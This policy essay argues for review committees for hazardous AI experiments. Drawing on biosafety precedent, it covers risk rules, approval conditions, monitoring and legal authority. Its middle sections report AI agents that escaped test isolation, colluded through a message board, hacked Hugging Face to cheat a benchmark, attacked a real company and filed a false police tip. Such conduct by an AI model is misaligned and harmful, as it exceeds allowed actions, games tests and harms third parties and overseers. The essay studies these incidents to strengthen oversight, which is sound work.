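Under P3CO, a safer method ruled out a project only if it was "equally efficacious". Read strictly, this lets a researcher reject any substitute by pointing to one thing it would not reveal. A committee reviewing AI research should ask how much information the team would lose by using the substitute, and whether the team could try it first and return for permission to run the riskier project if the answer to the research question remained unclear.

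### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows what the committee would need to know. Suppose an experiment raises the chance of averting some loss, *L*, by an amount *d*. It also has a probability *p* of causing a mishap that would cost *H*. The expected benefit is *d* × *L* and the expected harm is *p* × *H*, so the experiment is worth doing only if

*p* < *d* × *L* / *H*

If the mishap would be as bad as the loss that the experiment might avert, *L* and *H* cancel out. An experiment that improves the chance of averting a catastrophe by 0.1% is then worth doing only if its own chance of causing one is below 1 in 1,000. Three reviewers might estimate that chance as follows:

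| Estimated chance of a mishap | Expected benefit divided by expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Approve |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | Refuse |

These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, much less than the gap between Fouchier and his critics, but still too much to settle whether the committee should approve the work. Averaging does not necessarily settle it either, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest estimates is about 1 in 200, so the committee would refuse. The geometric average, which experts often use for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 1 in 3,200, so the committee would approve. If the members think each of the two estimates is equally likely to be right, they should use the ordinary average, and the higher estimate will nearly always determine the decision.

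The benefit is just as uncertain. If the experiment improves the chance of averting the catastrophe by 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. Researchers have no past data from which to estimate *d*, and they have an obvious interest in a high estimate.

The rule is more decisive when the possible harm is small. If a mishap with a tiny misaligned model would do a millionth of the damage the research might help avert, and *d* is still 0.1%, the limit is 1,000. No probability can exceed 1, so the experiment is worth doing even if a mishap is certain. The committee doesn't need a precise estimate for such a project and can save its time for the few experiments where *H* is enormous.

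The committee should also reject an experiment that passes the test if there is a good substitute. Suppose the full experiment has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and improves the chance of averting one by 0.1 percentage points. It passes, with a net gain of 0.05 points. But if a smaller model would give an improvement of 0.08 points with almost no risk, the committee should choose the smaller model, because the full experiment would add 0.02 points of benefit but 0.05 points of risk.

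When the members' estimates fall on both sides of the limit, it is most useful to find out why they disagree. One member may think the weights are easy to steal, while another assumes the model will be too weak to be dangerous. A trial on a less capable model could test the second assumption. If the disagreement remains, the committee has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. The people exposed to a catastrophe have not agreed to the experiment and mostly will not know about it, which is a good reason to make the researchers show that even a fairly pessimistic estimate falls within the limit.

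### Whether to look at all

Some people think nobody should do the most hazardous experiments, however carefully a committee weighs them. The US government takes this view of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The strongest reason is that researchers may create a danger that would otherwise not have existed for years, if ever. They cannot undo the discovery, and people with worse intentions can use it without repeating the expensive early failures. A reassuring result can also do damage, because a company may release a model too confidently if the testers weren't skilled enough to draw out its full ability.

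The argument for testing a model for dangerous skills is that leaving it untested does not make it safe. A company that tests its own model for hacking skill is examining something it already has and probably intends to sell, whereas a virus with a new combination of mutations may not exist anywhere until a laboratory makes it. If the model has the skill, users may discover it even if the company never tested for it. Companies also have a commercial reason not to test, since a bad result could delay a product.

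The case for the research is much stronger when researchers fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities before its release than when they build a new kind of misaligned model, because the second may produce a failure that would never have arisen on its own. Researchers can reply that they need a known example of misalignment to test their detectors, but this reply is weaker if a small model or a harmless stand-in would work.

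A committee that refuses a pre-release test as too dangerous should also want the company to delay the release. Otherwise, millions of users would find out what the model can do after the committee had stopped a few researchers from learning it. The committee can also approve a more limited test, in which the company stops training the model once it crosses the company's danger threshold. Knowing that the model has crossed the threshold may be enough to decide about a release, so the company may not need to find out how much further the model could go.

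### The model's own interests

If AI models can suffer, training one to be distressed or to pursue goals that researchers will then block may harm the model as well as endanger people. Nobody knows how to test reliably whether models can suffer. Unlike an accident, this harm would occur every time the experiment ran, so the committee would weigh it as a regular effect of the experiment rather than an unlikely one.

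A committee could reasonably ask for easy precautions against possible harm to the AI systems being tested, as animal-research committees do for animals. For example, it could ask researchers to run no more copies than the experiment needs. But it would be hard to justify refusing an important safety test on this ground alone while there is so little evidence that AI systems can be harmed.

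## Conditions, monitoring and stopping after approval

Most of the biosafety committees that GAO surveyed rarely or never refused an experiment, and Stanford's ethics panel turned nothing down in its first year. If an AI committee behaves similarly, it will improve safety mainly through the conditions it attaches to approvals, and only if somebody stops the experiment when those conditions are not met.

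### What biology attaches to an approval

Local biosafety committees set containment levels, and federal policy adds conditions for potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Most of biology's conditions have a fairly close equivalent in AI:

| Condition in biology | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Containment at a set biosafety level | Isolation: the model runs on machines that cannot reach the internet or the company's other systems |
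| A plan for reducing the risk, as a condition of funding | A plan that lists which safeguards are off, what the model is allowed to do, and who is watching |
| Review at least once a year | Constant monitoring, and a new review whenever the model or its tools change |
| An immediate halt if DGOF research appears, and notice within 24 hours | An immediate pause if the model acts outside its limits, and prompt notice to the committee and anyone affected |
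| Controls on who handles the most dangerous microbes | Custody of the weights: a list of every copy, restricted access and a date for deletion |
| Responsible communication of results | Limits on publishing the weights, the training data or the method |

The yearly check suits AI least, because a company may replace its leading model several times in a year. An approval should therefore lapse when the team moves to a stronger model or gives the model new tools. But AI researchers can watch an experiment far more closely than virologists can. Computers can record every action a model takes, and monitoring software can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

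Limits on publication work best if the committee sets them before the experiment starts. For a hacking experiment, the committee might require the team to report any newly discovered software flaw to the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing details of the flaw.

### The escape from OpenAI's hacking test

The best-documented failure of such conditions happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable public model, and on a stronger research prototype that it never meant to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step.

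OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. It relied on isolation instead, but the agents got around it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had already found and contained the attack by the time OpenAI made contact.

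The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the answers by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

### What a committee could have changed

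OpenAI had several chances to prevent or stop the attack:

| Date | What OpenAI staff knew | What a committee could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Safeguards would be off, and nobody would be monitoring the agents' reasoning | Monitoring, and a check that the tasks were solvable |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | A pause for the models involved, and a report to the committee |
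| June 27 | A security alarm led to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop | A pause until somebody outside the team had cleared the alarm |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service; they rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7 | No restart until staff could explain what the agents had been doing |
| July 19 | Another alarm led staff to stop the test | Little that would have helped Hugging Face, since the break-in had ended by July 13 |

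A committee could have objected to the original plan without foreseeing an escape. A short form listing which safeguards were off and which monitors were on would have revealed that nobody was watching the agents' reasoning in a hacking test with reduced safeguards. The committee could have allowed the reduced safeguards, since software that blocks hacking would spoil the measurement, but required monitoring software, which only watches and should barely affect it. Monitoring takes a moderate amount of extra computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers.

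The form could also have asked whether the tasks were possible. The test's creators had warned that some might not be, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join in, so a committee could have limited the length of each run, though OpenAI would have learned less about what the models could do with more time.

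Other problems appeared only once the models were running. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents got out through software flaws that nobody knew about. A committee would probably have read that the environment had passed its tests and approved it. The plan also would not have mentioned that agents working on separate tasks would start to cooperate, because OpenAI did not expect it.

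A committee could easily have missed the late-May warning too, because the activity occurred in training runs, not in the hacking test. If the approval had covered only the test, the duty to stop and report would not have applied to those runs. The duty should therefore cover all use of the model and the machines it shares with other experiments. One person would then have received both the May observation and the July outage report. As it was, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not realize that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

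The restart on July 7 was probably the best opportunity. By then staff had evidence of a serious compromise and had already stopped the work, so waiting would only have delayed it further. Agents reached the internet again on July 8. OpenAI had repaired the service, but the repair did not remove anything the prototype might have learned from training during the weeks when agents could use the message board.

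This is easier to see in hindsight. A busy committee that received a note in May about odd messages between agents might have done no more than the on-call staff did in June. OpenAI also regarded the test as routine, so a committee would have seen it only if the submission rules covered routine tests of leading models.

OpenAI says the monitoring it had by August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have been slower. The people who received the June alarm also decided to let the run continue, so an earlier alarm would have helped only if they had decided differently.

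### Isolation that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems.

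An outside partner's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, so these models did not have to defeat any isolation. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. In one test, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and continued after recognizing that it was real. In another test, a newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

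By September, Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

A form would not have caught this mistake, because Anthropic and its partner would both have written "no internet access" and believed it. Somebody needed to test the connection. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to do the following:

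- Check the isolation before every evaluation, and beforehand have the model itself try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
- Confirm that every task is solvable in principle.
- State in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed.
- Run a monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes outside those limits.

A committee could adopt this list almost unchanged and ask for evidence that the team had done each step. The list would not cover every case, since some tests need a live internet connection. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

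Researchers who deliberately build misaligned models can often test them without using real systems. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it with simulated tools. Whenever the model tried to run a command or open a connection, another language model generated a fake response. The misaligned model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated companies. A model might behave differently if it detects the simulation, so the results are less convincing than a live test. But the safety gain is so large that a committee should make simulated tools the default for such models and ask researchers to justify anything else.

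### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic reported milder incidents outside its hacking tests. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police website marked it as spam, and no investigator received it.

Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data or buying anything, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A careful reviewer might have noticed that gap, but better instructions might not have been enough. In a separate evaluation, the same model was supposed to stop before the final submission but submitted forms anyway because it expected another confirmation page (Search Engine Journal's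 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. A cautious committee would have ordered roughly the same thing, but it would probably also have wanted a say in when access resumed.

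The police were angrier about the delay. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, more than two months after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. Anthropic had acted faster in July, when it contacted the three hacked organizations three days after identifying the incidents, although it had trouble reaching one of them. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, the day it linked its own models to the attack.

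Biology's 24-hour limit would be reasonable for AI too, since a hacked company needs to change its passwords quickly. However, the limit would start only at discovery, so it would have shortened the delay in Philadelphia by about eight days. Anthropic would have had to review its records sooner to find the tip sooner. A committee could require somebody to check the logs of any experiment with internet access within a day or two.

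The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers to report some incidents, but not ones like these. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the requirement would cover a short list of serious events and exempt any that occurred during "red-teaming or other structured testing", when companies turn their safeguards off.

### How quickly to stop

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For Astra, the stronger model that followed, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff at any hour. If the staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way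 to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

The company has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its August reports do not identify those people. A committee should insist on names or job titles before the experiment begins, and on a deputy for nights and weekends.

The new rules would have changed the outcome on June 27 if staff had treated that alarm as serious, because they would have had to prove it false or pause the run. Even so, if OpenAI used both of its half-hours, agents working at the pace of the Hugging Face incident could take almost 300 more actions before anyone stopped them. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

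When Anthropic's new monitor for its own evaluations detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. For experiments with reduced safeguards, this seems better than alerting someone first and waiting for them to act. A false alarm wastes some computing and annoys the researchers, while a slow response can harm people who never agreed to take part.

Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The person who clears an alarm should therefore not be waiting for the experiment's results, and should record the reason so the committee can check it later.

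### Keeping track of the weights

After the attack, OpenAI encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it (OpenAI (2026)). By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. It then found another saved version still in light use, and shut that down on July 29. OpenAI probably did not have a complete list of saved versions at the time of the first shutdown.

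For hazardous experiments, the team should keep a list of every saved version of the model, starting the list before training begins. The list should also include models trained from the hazardous one or on its output, since misalignment can pass between models through harmless-looking data. OpenAI recognized part of this problem and stopped work on models derived from the prototype.

Deleting a model is the surest protection against theft, but deleting it too early destroys evidence. Investigators may want to rerun it to find out why it misbehaved, and other researchers may want to check the results. A sensible condition would be to encrypt the weights when the experiment ends, give the key to somebody outside the team, and delete everything on a fixed date unless the committee agrees to an extension.

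### Who decides that it is safe to restart

Critics argue that a company proves little by judging itself against its own standard. On July 20, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described how a model had escaped from isolation during earlier internal use. OpenAI had paused access, added safeguards, tested the safeguards by replaying some of the incidents, and then restored limited access. According to Kahn and Forlini, the model was the same prototype that helped attack Hugging Face. The new safeguards may have worked where OpenAI used them, but it had deliberately left them off during the hacking test.

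More broadly, the critics complain that companies describe in some detail what would make them stop but say very little about what would let them resume. For example, OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical threshold lets the company decide which safeguards are good enough for development to continue. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and then gives the company's own judgment of them. OpenAI has since released the model.

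In OpenAI's favor, its pauses in training were expensive, and it let outsiders investigate. But the expense does not show that the pauses were long enough, and the investigation was small. Two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to an extract published by beSpacific (2026). They concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The missed warnings of May and June mostly fell outside that scope, and OpenAI is reviewing those itself. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

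A committee could also set a vague standard and then declare that the company had met it. To avoid this, it should write the conditions for restarting into the original approval, before anyone is under pressure to resume. For a hacking test, it might require that staff can explain how the model got out, that outside testers have tried and failed to escape the repaired environment, and that the monitor catches most staged violations.

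People who did not build the monitor should design those violations. Anthropic reports that its new tools blocked every incident it had described in October. That is reassuring, but its engineers already knew what those incidents looked like, and the next model may do something different.

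## What could bind a private laboratory to the decision

A committee may be unable to enforce the conditions it sets. In US biology, enforcement depends mostly on federal funding, because a university that ignores its biosafety committee risks losing its grants. The companies that train the leading AI models get their money from investors and customers, so the threat of losing a grant would have little effect on them.

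Biology has this gap too. The U.S. government acknowledges in its 2026 policy on pathogen research that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every U.S. institution would require further legislation. An institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its research in the field, including projects that a company or charity pays for. An institution without such money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though not doing so may affect its chances of future federal funding and contracts.

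An AI committee would need some other source of authority:

| Source of authority | What it would take | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The company's consent | Any company that declines or changes its mind |
| Government contract | A clause in the contract | Companies that can do without government business |
| Access to computing | Cooperation from cloud providers, or an order to them | Companies with their own data centers |
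| License to hold or train powerful models | An act of Congress and an agency with inspectors | Foreign laboratories, and holders of models below the limit |
| Law requiring approval of each hazardous experiment | An act of Congress and a body that can decide quickly | Foreign laboratories, and teams that do not declare their experiments |

### Promises, contracts and computing

Voluntary agreements have mostly given outsiders access to models but no power over the company. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute would also suggest safety improvements, but neither task involves giving permission to begin an experiment.

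A company can make its promise harder to break by signing a contract with an outside panel, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. But the company must be willing to sign, and it can decline to renew. After the Hugging Face break-in, the security specialist John Strand asked whether the companies that got this wrong could be trusted to regulate themselves (CPO Magazine, *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold*).

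A government agency that buys AI services could require its suppliers to submit hazardous experiments for review. If the contract made compliance a condition of payment, a company that lied about complying might face the kind of lawsuit that now threatens universities. But a company with plenty of private customers can give up the contract, and an agency that relies on the company's models may not want to cancel it.

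Restricting access to computing looks more promising, since every AI laboratory needs it. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study by researchers at two AI safety organizations, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct supplies toward national defense. On a generous reading, the government could tell cloud providers to refuse customers it had not vetted. Mark and Scher think this is too likely to fail in court to rely on, because Congress wrote the act to secure supplies rather than restrict them. A company could also often run a hazardous fine-tuning experiment on its own machines, because fine-tuning needs little computing.

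### What licensing achieved in biology

US law already binds private laboratories in one part of biology. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that two 2002 laws require federal departments to list the microbes and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, nearly everyone who wants to keep one of these "select agents" must register first, regardless of who funds the research.

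Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, studied the program for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, as a possible model for AI. They treat registration as a license, which works as follows:

1. The laboratory applies to work with particular agents and names an official who is responsible for compliance.
2. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people who will have access.
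3. Federal inspectors visit the laboratory and check its plans for security, safety and emergencies.
4. The laboratory renews its registration every three years. Inspectors return at least once in between, often unannounced.

Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a select agent resist a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. From 2014 to 2021 the program received 113 requests about such experiments. It decided that 20 met the definition, and refused eight. Local biosafety committees refuse far less often, probably in part because their members work for the same institutions as the applicants, while the program's reviewers did not. But the program's category contains only experiments that the government already considers especially dangerous, so one would expect more refusals anyway.

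The program also suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. Anderson-Samways and Acharya infer that the program has probably made the world safer. The suspensions and revocations show that the government will stop a laboratory's work, whereas NIH can only threaten to withdraw funding. The program's effect on accidents is harder to judge because nobody has a reliable count from before it began. All three people interviewed for the study thought registration was effective, but they were former officials of the agency that helps run the program.

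Licensing has been a burden on researchers. One interviewee, now a senior official at a high-containment laboratory, said a colleague faced a year's wait to register. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. *Trimming tiers* lists security measures for the most dangerous agents: at least three barriers, continuing checks on whether staff are suitable, and guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes unless the barriers can delay an intruder for longer. The published evidence conflicts on whether licensing has slowed research on defenses against disease.

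An AI license could apply to any company that trains or holds a model above a set level of ability, and the company would still need separate approval for listed experiments. Inspectors could then visit without an invitation, and the government could order the work to stop. The burden on AI research as a whole might be small, judging by biology, where only nine of 276 registered institutions were proposing or doing the restricted experiments.

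Two features of the program would transfer badly to AI: its long waits and its reliance on a list of agents. A company may replace its leading model several times during a year's wait, and a list can miss newly engineered pathogens. Canada requires a license for potentially dangerous work on engineered pathogens as well as listed ones, and applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer this combination of a list and case-by-case judgment. But it needs skilled inspectors, and governments have found AI experts hard to hire.

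### What US law would allow

Congress would almost certainly have to create a system of review that binds private laboratories. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to show clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 when it rejected a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher find no agency with clear authority over the development of leading AI models.

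The agency would then have to write its rules quickly enough to be useful. A major federal rule can go through 90 days of White House review, up to 60 days of public comment and a second 90-day review. That adds up to about eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. If the agency wants the same information from ten or more companies, getting permission to ask can take over 200 days. Congress can exempt an agency from these steps, and Mark and Scher think it should. A panel could decide individual cases much faster, but its criteria might already be out of date.

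The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, creates a different obstacle. Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops somebody from speaking before they have spoken. A company that trains a model on its own machines is not obviously saying anything to anyone, so a rule about training is fairly safe. The difficulty grows when the government restricts what leaves the building:

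| What the government restricts | Likely protection, according to Mark and Scher |
|---|---|
| Weights | Probably none, because they instruct a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas |
| Training code | Probably some, because people write, read and discuss it |
| Research papers | Strong for academic work, and possibly weaker for a company's |

The distinction between weights and code comes mainly from a dispute in the 1990s. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an arms-export license. Federal courts ruled that his source code, which people can read, was protected as speech, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only machines use. The case is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Courts have since upheld several restrictions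 on software because of what the software did, regardless of what it expressed.

Even if weights turn out to be protected, a licensing system could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. That last requirement conflicts with the idea that researchers should prove a dangerous experiment is safe enough. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by keeping the rules on training and storing models separate from any rules on publication.

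Classifying AI research so that researchers could not publish it without permission would be much harder to defend. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about how to build nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. But to block publication, the government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In 1979, a judge did stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

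Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet caused the kind of destruction that would persuade a court. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence, but a company can recover from a stolen password, so the harm may not count as "irreparable". A committee would therefore have its strongest legal authority over the experiment and its weakest over the paper that describes it. This is another reason to agree with the company on limits to publication before the work begins.

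### What current AI rules require

No current AI rule described here requires a company to ask permission to run an individual experiment. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how it meets two of the main rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The duties it covers concern a developer's general risk management, such as assessing and reducing severe risks, reporting on its models, protecting them and responding to incidents.

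The EU code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

New York and Illinois have also passed bills that require developers to have a framework for reducing risk, according to CPO Magazine. The Illinois bill adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety failures and a yearly outside audit. California's law may be the most useful to a committee, because it lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If a company wrote into that framework that it would not start certain experiments without a panel's approval, the promise would have some legal force, though the company could still amend the framework later.

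The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model that was out of control and posed a serious threat. A developer that failed to comply could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The department could use this power only after an experiment had gone wrong. Senator Paul's Risky Research Review Act would require approval of individual projects beforehand, but only for federally funded life-science research. The select agent program's rule on restricted experiments is therefore still the closest US example of what an AI committee would need.

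### The cryptography findings of 2026

The US government influenced one kind of hazardous AI research in 2026 without a committee or a new law. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

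Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) recounts that in November the company showed another set of findings to several cryptographers before publishing them. A group of experts then issued its own assessment and found no practical break of the standards concerned. This was a sensible way to review a paper, but it did not prevent a leak. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a man who said he had been briefed posted the paper's title in scrambled form, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning.

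The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government systems, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP, which took the companies' joint statement as a sign that they were still running tests.

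*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report (VandeHei, 2026), compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the text that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, the private conversations date back to the summer, and it is unclear whether every laboratory paused. The same text says the NSA "rejected or pulled back" some leading models. If that is accurate, the agency has already exercised something close to a veto.

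This arrangement had some advantages over a formal committee. The companies were talking to people who understood codebreaking, nobody had to wait for Congress, and the secret was kept for months. But the government has published no criteria for such a request, and the public cannot tell who made the decision or whether a company ignored it. A company that disagreed would have no obvious way to appeal. It is also unclear what the NSA could have done if both companies had refused.

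Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) against slowing the research at all, because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers also come to trust a code when it survives attempts to break it. She does welcome coordination with security agencies and caution about disclosure. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no such company would make the same argument.

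Her argument is strong for cryptography, where the weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and an early warning gives people time to change their systems. Like other arguments for looking for weaknesses, it applies better to testing a model before release than to building misaligned models. A review also need not end in a pause; a panel could have let the cryptography work continue while restricting who saw the results and how the companies stored them, which is roughly what the companies say they did.

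### Losing ground to rivals

In their joint statement, the companies also point out that there are laboratories outside the United States. If a laboratory has to wait for permission and its rivals do not, the rivals may overtake it, which would leave the least careful developers with the most capable models. This is a serious argument against relying on voluntary promises, which most disadvantage the companies that keep them. It has less force against a US law, which would bind every domestic competitor but not foreign ones.

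How much a company loses by waiting for a review depends on which work is delayed. A company does not sell its deliberately deceptive models, so delaying one by a month hardly affects its competitive position. Delaying its main training run does more harm. If the company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week review uses up about 15% of that lead. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, but one pause after an embarrassing incident does not show that a company could accept the same delay for every model.

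Supporters of binding review can reply that very few laboratories can run the most dangerous experiments. These experiments require a leading model, and a company that keeps its model's weights private controls who can alter them. So a law would only need to cover a handful of companies, and a team whose proposal was refused could not easily take it elsewhere.

The reply is sound for now, but it weakens as other developers catch up. Once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, people with modest computing power can repeat the fine-tuning. Refusing an experiment may therefore only delay it, though the delay is still useful if somebody uses the time. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, plan to move their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027, and every month before others find the same weaknesses helps.

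Review might even protect a laboratory's lead. US intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the cryptography work. A rival that steals the result of a hazardous experiment doesn't have to run the experiment itself, so a panel that insists on secure storage may slow the rival more than the laboratory. But every reviewer who reads the plans could also leak them.

The hardest case is an experiment that a foreign laboratory is likely to run anyway. If a US panel refuses it, the danger still arises and American defenders know less about it. A law could provide a faster review when there is evidence that a rival is close to running the experiment, much as the 2026 pathogen policy allows expedited review for work critical to national security. Every applicant would then have a reason to say that a rival was close, so the panel would need its own source of intelligence to check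 the claim.
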